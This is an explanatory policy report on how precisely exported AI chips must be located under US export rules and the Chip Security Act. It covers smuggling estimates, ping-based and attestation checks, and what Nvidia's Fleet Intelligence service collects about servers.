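# How Precisely AI Chips Must Be Located, and What Location Checks Reveal About Their Users

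## Why governments want to know where AI chips are

Location verification means checking remotely where an AI chip is after its maker has sold it. AI chips are data-center processors that companies use to train or run AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, especially to China, but smugglers take them there anyway. US officials have no dependable way to find out where a chip has gone once it leaves the country.

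The idea of checking a chip's location remotely dates back at least to 2024, when the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, proposed it in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require such checks for export-controlled chips. Two months later, in its AI Action Plan, the White House told the government to explore location features on AI chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

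### What the export rules restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, decides on license applications and investigates violations. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts the first broad controls on AI chips, which BIS issued on October 7, 2022, and tightens them a year later. The controls apply to chips above a performance threshold, so an H100, one of Nvidia's data-center GPUs, needs a license for export to China, while a standard gaming card does not.

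The US keeps changing its restrictions on where AI chips can be sold. China is among the more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, which face the strictest rules, but the policy on selling it some chips has loosened. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and similar chips case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). A rule in force since November 19, 2026 adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in those five countries would pass chips on. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter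 reports the sale.

The need for a license depends only partly on where the chips will go. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs one wherever it plans to put the chips, including Malaysia and Singapore. BIS repeated this in May 2026 guidance, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* concludes from it that exporters cannot rely on a buyer's physical location alone.

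In 2009 BIS took the view that selling computing time over a network is not an export, and it kept that view for years, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent restricted chips in a data center abroad. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that supplies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in the embargoed countries or Macau. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is roughly 750 H100s.

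### From the designer to the customer

An H100 chip passes through several companies before it reaches a data center in Malaysia. Nvidia designs it, and a contract manufacturer in Taiwan makes it. A server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo then mounts it in a server, usually with seven others. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes two routes from there to the buyer. Some buyers deal directly with Nvidia or the server builder. Others buy through one of a few large distributors, which rarely sell to the final buyer themselves and instead work through resellers, smaller firms scattered around the world.

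The last company in the chain is the operator, which owns or runs the servers. Export rules usually treat the operator as the end user. Its customers, who rent computing time on the chips, may be in another country.

For each shipment, the exporter files an electronic record with the US government stating what it is sending, how many and to whom. These filings do not show which chips are in a given building today, and the general recordkeeping rules do not require anyone to keep an inventory. An exception is a class of data centers that BIS has approved in advance, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

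The law gives exporters little reason to keep tracking chips after a resale. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a distributor or reseller does next unless they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips, that is, to move them to a place or user that the export authorization does not allow. Warning signs oblige a company to ask questions, and it may not deliberately avoid learning the answers. A foreign reseller that diverts chips is also liable, because US rules still apply to the chips after export. But to prove a violation, BIS would need company records in another country, and perhaps a visit, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this is practical without that government's formal cooperation. In practice, exporters tend to lose track of chips at the first resale, and BIS tends to lose track of them soon after.

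Smugglers exploit this lack of visibility. Erich Grunewald, an export-control researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country typically imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on to China, after which the shell company disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of GPUs or 10,000. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found from Chinese government records and trade data that universities and research institutes in China were probably acquiring restricted Nvidia chips directly, rather than through a chain of brokers.

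BIS can send inspectors to check serial numbers, which provides some of the best evidence available, but it has far too few inspectors. The administration has requested $450 million for the whole agency in fiscal 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still not be enough. Inspectors can also be deceived. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers set up dummy servers with counterfeit labels in place of machines already in China.

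### How many chips reach China

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats the diversion of AI chips to China as beyond dispute and its exact volume as unknown. Hardly anyone who studies the trade agrees with the 2025 claim by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion."

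*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on the AI industry, gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. It estimates that smugglers brought in a median of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer chip counts for more than one. The roughly 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case, for example, come to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the median, smuggled chips would make up around a third of China's computing power for AI.

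Epoch AI estimated the figure from both ends of the smuggling route. At the exporting end, it added up all the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations for 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false or inflated and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. That last adjustment affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, with anything from a tenth to four-fifths plausible, and drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because none exist for chip smuggling. The resulting median was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

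At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of gray-market vendors in 2024 (between 38 and 150) by the number of chips each sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that bypass the vendors, for a total of about 700,000 chips. The published estimate blends the two figures.

The two estimates roughly agree, but this is less reassuring than it seems because some of the same chips probably appear in both. Two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversions, and the Megaspeed evidence is contested. Nvidia could not find some 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips in a 2025 audit but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Epoch AI's model allows that Megaspeed may have smuggled nothing. The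 upper bound also deserves caution because blending the two estimates narrows the range, and the estimate from the Chinese end alone runs up to 2.3 million.

An older estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips, and used the sellers' claims to estimate a stock of around 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024. Its model, which also used press reports, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled that year, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000, but the similarity is weak confirmation because Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

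Customs statistics provide a check that does not rely on brokers or reporters. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap does not measure smuggling, because two countries' records can differ for legitimate reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. But it is about what one would expect if smugglers were moving servers through Malaysia on the scale that the indictments describe.

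These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Location checks can help only with the smuggled chips, because a server in Malaysia that a Chinese company uses over the internet is still at its declared location.

### Checking from a distance

Most proposals for a remote check combine two techniques, attestation and the timing of replies.

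Attestation establishes which chip is responding to a remote computer. Each of Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs carries a secret cryptographic key. When the remote computer sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip uses the key to sign that number together with its identity and the state of its software. The remote computer can then verify that the signature came from that chip. The random number prevents a smuggler from recording a valid reply and replaying it later. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, explains in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that taking the key out of the chip would require highly specialized tools.

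Ping-based location verification limits how far a chip can be from a known place. A trusted computer at that place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out mainland China, which begins some 2,000 kilometers to the north. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or someone may be delaying the reply.

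A location check needs both timing, which shows that the responding computer is near the landmark, and attestation, which identifies the chip. Avellar and Grunewald rate the combination as highly effective and not invasive, though it cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. CSET prefers it to other remote methods, provided that inspectors follow up its leads, but warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

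A GPS receiver calculates its position from faint satellite signals, which data center walls often block. The signals are also easy to counterfeit, as both AI Frontiers and Transformer point out. Phone owners rarely want to fake their location, but a smuggler who controls the room where a chip is kept could use fake signals to make it appear to be in any city. Response times are harder to abuse because no signal can travel faster than light. A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip look farther from the landmark than it is, but he cannot make it look closer.

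Designers can choose how precisely such a check locates a chip. It could establish only that the chip is outside a banned country or inside a named one, or it could place the chip in a metropolitan area, at a particular facility, or with a particular operator or customer. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, told AI Frontiers that a timing check would reveal nothing about what a customer does with a chip, "not even where exactly the chip is." That imprecision is an advantage if the aim is to catch chips that have crossed into China, but less clearly so under rules that also depend on who owns the buyer and who rents the machines. Designers therefore need to decide how precise a check must be for its purpose, and to know what each increase in precision would reveal about operators and their customers.

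## What the Chip Security Act asks a location check to prove

Congress may soon use the Chip Security Act to settle what a location check is for, though the bill had not become law by early December 2026. The first version, introduced in May 2025, required "location verification" without defining it. The narrower 2026 versions require a way to tell whether a chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern," which mainly means countries under a US arms embargo. A check can detect such diversion without finding out where the chip is.

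### Three versions of the bill

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan sponsored a nearly identical House bill of the same name. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a rewritten version 42–0 on March 26, 2026. Rehman's (2026) critical blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its central provisions.

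In late June Huizenga offered a third version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The full text is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| Version | What the check must establish | Deadline for the requirement | Accepted mechanisms |
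|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | The chip's location, to an unstated precision | 180 days after enactment | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that verifies location |
| March 2026, House committee | Whether the chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern," to the "maximum extent practicable" | One year | Site audits, company attestations, location trackers and others |
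| June 2026, proposed amendment | The same, so far as it is consistent with recommendations that the Commerce Department first sends to Congress | One year | Site audits, company attestations, ping-based checks and others that Commerce accepts |

The June amendment apparently never came to a vote. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, the majority party's list of amendments for floor debate, does not include it, and Huizenga's only entry there concerns missile technology for Australia and Britain. The House passed its defense bill 219 to 206 on July 22, MeriTalk reported, while the Senate's version was stalled.

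In mid-July the senators in charge of the defense bill planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to a package of amendments, according to a press report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks posted as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Chalfant (2026) reported in late August, in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, that all three were in the Senate's version of the defense bill despite opposition from the White House and the tech industry. Beijing had also objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

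Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills for the first time on December 3, according to Politico reporting cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, calls Scott the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put the bills in the final NDAA. As of December 4 they had not released its text but expected to within days.

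It is uncertain which version of the Chip Security Act the final bill will contain, but recent summaries point to the 2026 wording because they describe a choice of methods that the 2025 bill did not offer. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals as options, and Faisal describes "location tracking or inventory monitoring."

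### From location to diversion

Suppose BIS has licensed a server for a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and someone moves it to another company's building in Kuala Lumpur. The 2025 Senate bill would have required the license holder to report this promptly after obtaining "credible information" that the server was not at the location in the license application or had gone to a different user. To detect the move, a check would need to be about as precise as the application, which typically gives an address.

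The 2026 duty would not require a check to detect the move, because Kuala Lumpur is not in a destination of concern. The move might still violate the license, and BIS could punish it. Both versions would cover a server that turned up in Shenzhen.

The June amendment defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that the Secretary of Commerce adds, so a check that ruled out only China would be incomplete. From Kuala Lumpur, the 10-millisecond reply that rules out China does not quite rule out Myanmar, another embargoed country, whose southern tip is less than 850 kilometers away. Ruling out Myanmar too would take a reply within about 8 milliseconds.

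Commerce could make the task harder, without a change in the law, by adding countries to the list. If it added Thailand, one of the five countries that came under new license requirements in November, a chip in Kuala Lumpur would have to reply in just under 3 milliseconds, because the Thai border is only about 280 kilometers away.

Because the Act says "illegally", location alone can't always show whether a chip counts as smuggled. An H200 that BIS had licensed for a buyer in Shanghai would be in a destination of concern lawfully, so whoever runs the check would also need to know which chips have such licenses. If the Shanghai buyer then sold the chip to an unlicensed company in the same city, a country-level check would not detect the sale. It is also unclear whether "diverted to destinations of concern" covers a chip that was already in one. Licensed chips are a minor problem for now because,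 according to Faisal, Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s.

The June amendment also changes what triggers a report. The 2025 version required one when a license holder had credible evidence that something was wrong. The June version would let Commerce require one whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. Commerce would first have to allow a reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism. Evidence of tampering could also trigger a report.

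This change makes sense if the aim is to catch smugglers, who can defeat a ping by keeping the chip offline. But a chip in a warehouse or behind a broken network connection also fails to confirm its location. The number of false alarms would depend heavily on how long Commerce considers reasonable, which the amendment leaves to the final rule.

Remote use gets little attention. The June amendment would direct Commerce to study ways to tell whether someone has illegally diverted *or accessed* a chip, but the duty that follows refers only to diversion.

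### Four ways to satisfy the duty

The 2025 bills accepted almost any security mechanism that verified location. The June amendment gives a list:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end user's approved destination;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with US headquarters, its subsidiary, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
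- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern.

"Attestation" here means a company's declaration, not a chip's signed reply. A company could make the declaration without any chip sending anything.

Commerce would choose among the four mechanisms, and one could be enough. All of them would satisfy the same duty, but how much the US government learned would depend mostly on which one Commerce picked. An auditor who checks serial numbers in a server hall learns the address, the operator and the number of chips. A ping establishes only a maximum distance from a landmark. A company's declaration need not mention where any particular chip is.

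Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. An operator that knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors give short notice. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection doesn't require it, and it fits the allegations about dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Commerce could require surprise visits in its rule, since the definition doesn't prevent them.

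To use the declaration option, the US company must certify, in a way that can be checked, that it keeps continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. A large American cloud company that runs its own data centers abroad could probably do this, but a distributor that gives up control of its servers when it sells them could not. The condition mentions only US companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a foreign entity that Commerce considers reliable would have to certify.

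Commerce could also vary the mechanisms "by geographical region and by party," depending on how it judges the diversion risk. It might accept declarations from an American cloud company in Ireland but require pings from a little-known operator that bought its servers through a reseller in Malaysia. Checks would then be somewhat less intrusive for low-risk operators, but two data centers in the same city could face checks of quite different precision.

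### Limits and deadlines

The June amendment states that it does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality. Its two examples are a kill switch, which would let someone disable the chip remotely, and geofencing, which would stop the chip from working outside an approved area. It also states that it does not direct Commerce to require location verification that involves physical changes to hardware, or mechanisms that meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity.

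These provisions are weaker than bans because they establish only that the act does not order Commerce to impose such features. The same list also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export control law. Still, the provisions are a clear retreat from the 2025 bills, which directed Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Those bills also called for a study of workload verification, or ways to check what computations a chip is running. Such checks would have gone beyond the chip's location to what its users were doing with it. The June amendment mentions neither study, though Commerce could still examine other methods of preventing unauthorized use.

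The hardware provision also affects precision, because Commerce could not use the act to require a GPS receiver or a new tamper-resistant component. A remote check would have to work with the keys and processors already in the chips, plus new software or firmware, and the network would limit its accuracy.

The amendment applies to chips and computers for data centers. It excludes central processing units, chips that mainly route network traffic, and anything inside the United States. It also exempts companies that only manufacture chips to someone else's design, so its duties would apply to Nvidia but not to its contract manufacturer in Taiwan.

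Commerce would start an assessment on the day of enactment and report to Congress within 210 days on the mechanisms it planned to propose. It would propose regulations within 270 days of enactment and issue a final rule within a year. If the president signed the NDAA in December 2026, the final rule would be due by December 2027. The techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so the initial rule would have to rely on methods that exist by then.

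The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America.

Improvements would take longer. Commerce would have two years to assess whether better mechanisms were worth adding and up to two more to require them, so the first upgrade could come as late as the end of 2030. Rehman considers the deadlines in the committee's version far too slow and wants Commerce to treat them as upper limits. Commerce could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, it found that they unduly burdened US competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

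### The separate power to keep a record

Although the duty has narrowed, Commerce's power to collect information has not. The 2025 Senate bill and the June amendment both allow Commerce to verify the ownership and location of any covered chip abroad and to "maintain a record" that includes each chip's location and current end user. This would be a chip registry (a record of each chip's identity, owner and intended location) that also lists the chip's actual location and user. Neither version requires Commerce to create one.

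A ping alone cannot fill in such a record, because response times do not show who runs a server. Companies would have to supply that information, and the June amendment greatly widens the group that must do so. In 2025, Commerce's power to require it covered only those with a license or other authorization to export or transfer the chips. By June 2026 it covered anyone involved in a covered chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer, apparently including a data center's security contractor.

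Neither text defines "location" or "end-user," so the record's entry for location could be a country, a city or a street address. The end user is usually the operator, so the record would not ordinarily list customers. The June amendment requires Commerce to give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops later enhancements to the checks, but sets no such requirement for the record. However, the whole section is subject to the provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that restricts public disclosure of companies' information, which the amendment extends to it.

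*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the committee's version of the bill, puts the government's cost at $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That would pay for about ten more BIS employees at $240,000 each a year, who would finish regulations, process license applications, find unlicensed exporters and write reports. The listed tasks do not include running landmark servers or maintaining a registry of every exported chip, so the estimate fits a scheme in which companies do the checking and report failures to BIS. A detailed registry might cost more.

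The Congressional Budget Office also expected that answering requests for information would cost companies without licenses less than $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats a private-sector mandate as expensive. It assumed that these companies would have the information readily available, which may be optimistic for chips that have passed through several resellers. The estimate excludes what licensed exporters would spend on the location checks, because the relevant law does not count the conditions of an export license as a mandate.

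### How precise an answer each question needs

The versions of the bill and the existing export rules raise different legal questions, which need different levels of precision. The table gives the least precise answer that would settle each one.

| Legal question | Where it arises | Coarsest answer that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Has someone illegally moved the chip to a destination of concern? | Main duty in the 2026 versions | Outside every such country; if the chip is inside one, its license must also be checked |
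| Has the chip left the country that its license names? | Existing export rules | Inside a named country |
| Is the chip at the location in the license application? | Reporting duty in the 2025 version | At a facility, if the application gives an address |
| Are the chips still at the approved destination? | Audit option in the 2026 versions | At a facility, with a count of the chips |
| Is the chip still with the user in the license application? | Reporting duty in the 2025 version | With a particular operator |
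| Where is the chip, and who is its current end user? | Power to keep a record | With a particular operator, plus a location of unstated precision |
| Does the operator, or a customer renting the chip, have its headquarters in China? | Existing export rules | With a particular operator or customer, plus information about its ownership |

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports the bill, said that exported chips should carry a tag "so we can tell what country it goes to," Faisal reports. Identifying the country, the second row of the table, requires slightly more than the 2026 duty. For example, a reply that places a chip somewhere in Malaysia, Singapore or Sumatra would not identify the country, but it would show that the chip was not in China.

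None of these questions calls for locating a chip to a metropolitan area. Knowing that a chip is somewhere in greater Kuala Lumpur is more than the 2026 duty requires, and it would not have shown that the chip was at the address in its license application. It could still help an investigator, because a chip licensed for Johor should not be in Kuala Lumpur. That is a reason to collect such data when something already looks wrong, but a weaker reason to collect it routinely from every chip.

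Locating chips more precisely does not help answer the questions about users. If a Malaysian operator sells its servers to a Chinese company and leaves them in their racks, their responses to a ping will not change. To learn about the sale, Commerce would need an audit, a company's report or an up-to-date record. The bill lets Commerce demand that information about every exported chip it covers, including those that have passed every location check.

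## Identifying the chip: attestation and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

A smuggler who moved a chip to China could leave a cheaper one in its old place to answer the landmark server. Attestation is meant to expose the substitute. Nvidia already runs a version of it daily on some customers' chips through Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that also records a location for each server.

### How a chip proves its identity

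Nvidia gives each GPU a secret key during manufacturing, and the key should never leave the chip. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the chip's signatures, but not to forge them. A certificate signed by Nvidia confirms that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. Further certificates link that one to a root key that Nvidia controls, forming a certificate chain. The verifier, the computer that carries out the check, needs to trust only the root key.

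A check then runs as follows:

1. The verifier issues a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The chip measures its own state. Each measurement is a short digest of a piece of firmware or a setting, and even a small change to the original produces a different digest.
3. The chip signs the measurements together with the nonce. Nvidia calls the result "evidence." According to Nvidia's *GPU Evidence*, it is generally a transcript in SPDM, an industry protocol that devices use to authenticate themselves.
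4. The verifier follows the certificate chain to Nvidia's root and confirms that no certificate has expired or lost its validity. It then checks the signature and compares the nonce with the one it issued.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the values it expects for that firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's own Remote Attestation Service verifies the chips. It takes the expected values from files that Nvidia generates whenever it builds a new version of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts a GPU. Other companies can also verify Nvidia's chips, as an Intel service does for the H100 and B200. A government that did not want Nvidia to judge its own customers could therefore use another verifier, though any verifier depends on Nvidia's certificates.

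Nvidia's attestation software has separate error codes for a mismatched nonce, an invalid signature, a broken certificate chain and unexpected firmware. An export check should distinguish between these failures. A bad signature suggests an impostor, while unexpected firmware may come from a careless update on a chip that has correctly proved its identity. The firmware result still matters, because someone who altered the firmware might be able to misuse the chip's key.

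Passing attestation shows that a particular chip answered recently and was running approved firmware. It doesn't show who owns the chip or where it is, since an H200 in Shenzhen can sign a nonce as well as one in Kuala Lumpur. To connect the chip to an export license, BIS would also need a record of which chip went to which buyer.

In a location check, the landmark server has to time the signed exchange. If it timed an ordinary ping and collected the signature separately, another computer could answer the ping while the chip signed from a different country.

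### The server in between

A GPU has no internet connection of its own, so the server's main processor, which runs the operating system and handles network traffic, has to pass the nonce to the chip and the evidence back. Nvidia's *Architecture* describes a similar route for operating data in Fleet Intelligence. The data goes from the GPU through Nvidia's driver and management software to an "agent," a small program on the server, which sends it out.

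The verifier does not have to trust the server relaying the messages. If the server altered the evidence, the signature would no longer match, and if it sent old evidence, the nonce would be wrong. But the server can still block or delay messages. It can also forward the nonce to a chip somewhere else and return a valid signature, which only the timing could expose.

A remote check therefore needs the operator's cooperation. Someone with administrator rights must install the software, keep it running and let it reach the verifier over the network. Fleet Intelligence has an offline mode for operators who keep their machines off the internet for security. In this mode, described in Nvidia's *Usage*, the agent writes its data to local files. An auditor could read these files later, but a landmark server cannot use them to time a reply from the machine.

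Nvidia also mentions an "out-of-band" collector in its *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. The term normally means that the collector works through a server's separate management controller instead of its main operating system. Nvidia describes the collector as a source of health data and does not mention using it for attestation.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as opt-in software that customers would install themselves to monitor GPU usage, configuration and errors. It published an early version of the agent's code, *fleet-intelligence-agent* 0.3.4, on March 3, 2026, and version 1.2.1 on April 28. The service was generally available by May 13, when Converge Digest (2026) reported the launch. It is free for data-center customers and was voluntary at launch, before Nvidia's November 2026 requirement for overseas cloud providers.

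To enroll a server, an administrator creates a token in Nvidia's web portal, installs the agent and runs a command that includes the token. The server appears in the customer's inventory within about five minutes. The token ties the server to the customer's account, so Nvidia knows which company enrolled it before receiving any location data. A single "unenroll" command deletes the credentials and stops the data exports.

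By default, the agent sends telemetry (operating data such as power draw and temperature) every minute, an inventory of the server every hour and attestation evidence every 24 hours, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*. Customers can change the intervals and run an integrity check on demand. Nvidia retained the data for 365 days by default, according to the *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. At these settings, a year's record for one server would contain about half a million telemetry exports and 365 attestations.

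Fleet Intelligence supports more chips than it can attest. At launch it covered the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, and Nvidia added the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips in version 1.4. Attestation works only on Blackwell and newer chips, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*. So for Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, the service reports serial numbers and temperatures without cryptographic proof of which chip sent the data.

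The daily check leaves out Hopper chips because of a limit in the service more than in the hardware. Nvidia's attestation software can collect evidence from Hopper chips, and Intel verifies H100s. Extending the check to Hopper might therefore take only a software change, which matters because the June amendment to the Chip Security Act would not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips.

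Customers can group their servers by site into "compute zones." Nvidia's 2026 user guide lists data centers, states and countries as examples. The operator supplies the label when it enrolls a server, and Nvidia's *Inventory* shows a server without one as "Unassigned." An honest operator's label can be more precise than any ping because it may identify the building, but a dishonest operator can enter a false one.

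Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, the report includes when each server enrolled and, where relevant, when someone removed it. An operator could attach such a report to the periodic declarations that the June amendment would accept. The signature would show that nobody had edited the report after Nvidia's service produced it, but not that the operator's own labels were accurate.

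### What leaves the customer's premises

Nvidia has released the agent's code so that customers can check what it collects. The categories below come from three sources in version 1.2.1: *collector* (2026), which assembles each data package; *machineinfo* (2026), which describes the server; and *attestation* (2026). The details of the GPUs, disks and network connections come from Nvidia's *Get detailed node information*, which documents the record the service keeps for each server.

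| Category | Fields |
|---|---|
| Data package | Collection ID, machine ID, time, the agent's configuration settings |
| Server identity | Hostname, system ID, machine ID, boot ID, start time |
| Software | Operating system and its image; versions of the kernel, agent, GPU driver, CUDA (Nvidia's programming platform), GPU management software and container software |
| GPUs | Model, manufacturer, architecture and memory; for each GPU, its serial number, unique ID, chassis serial number, board ID, bus ID, two index numbers and VBIOS version |
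| Main processor and memory | Processor type, manufacturer, architecture and number of cores; total memory |
| Disks | For each disk or partition, its name, type, size, space used, file system, mount point, partition ID, hardware ID and parent devices; the disk that holds containers |
| Network | For each connection, its name, private IP address and hardware (MAC) address |
| Attestation | For each GPU, its architecture, certificate, signed evidence, nonce, driver version, VBIOS version and a format version; the result code and message, success or failure, any error message and the time the agent last obtained a nonce |
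| Telemetry | GPU power, temperature, clock speed, utilization, memory use and errors; traffic and faults on the links between GPUs; use of the main processor, memory, disks and network |
| Health | The state of each monitored component, with errors, warnings and other events |
| Operator's labels | Compute zone and node group (a set of similar machines) |

The service's record for each server also contains its public IP address, city, region, country, latitude and longitude. It includes the enrollment time, the latest update, any tags the customer has added and the result of the latest integrity check.

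None of these fields is meant to hold the names of the operator's customers or the content of their computations, although a hostname, tag or disk path could contain a customer's name by accident. Outsiders may still be able to infer a good deal about the customers and their computations from the operating data.

The chip signs only the attestation evidence. The agent reads everything else from the server's software, which the operator controls, and an operator could run a modified agent. The data can also be wrong by accident. An early version of the service listed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs, an error Nvidia fixed in version 1.3. For an investigator, a serial number in Fleet Intelligence is therefore closer to a company's declaration than to a reading from the chip.

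A location check needs very little of this data. Operators can turn off metrics, events, health details, machine information and attestation individually. They could apparently keep the signed evidence from attestation and drop most of the rest, although Nvidia does not recommend this configuration or say how well the service would work with it.

### How Nvidia estimates the location

Reuters, citing people familiar with the project, reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built a way to estimate which country its chips were in and had shown it privately to customers. According to TechInformed's summary of the report, the software would use GPU telemetry and the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. It would build on the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data during processing and include attestation, and would come first to Blackwell chips. The Decoder,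 citing the same report, described its accuracy as comparable to that of other internet-based location services.

Nvidia's public statement at the time mentioned health, integrity and inventory but not location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could locate hardware.

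The documentation now shows that every server's record includes location fields. In the agent code from April 2026, the package that describes the server contains no city or coordinates, so the service probably works them out after the data arrives. Nvidia does not explain the method in its user guides, agent documentation or release notes. The 1.5 release notes mention new "latency metrics," but these measure how quickly the service processes incoming data, not distance. The Reuters report is therefore the only source for the delay-based method.

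The service might instead estimate the server's location by looking up its public IP address in a database. Nvidia records that address, and the agent has a function that uses it to identify the cloud provider. A false location is much easier to produce with an address lookup than with a delay measurement. The agent can send its traffic through a proxy, an intermediary computer that companies commonly use for security, and the lookup would then return the proxy's location. A server in China that connected through Singapore could appear to be in Singapore. The same detour would only lengthen a measured delay.

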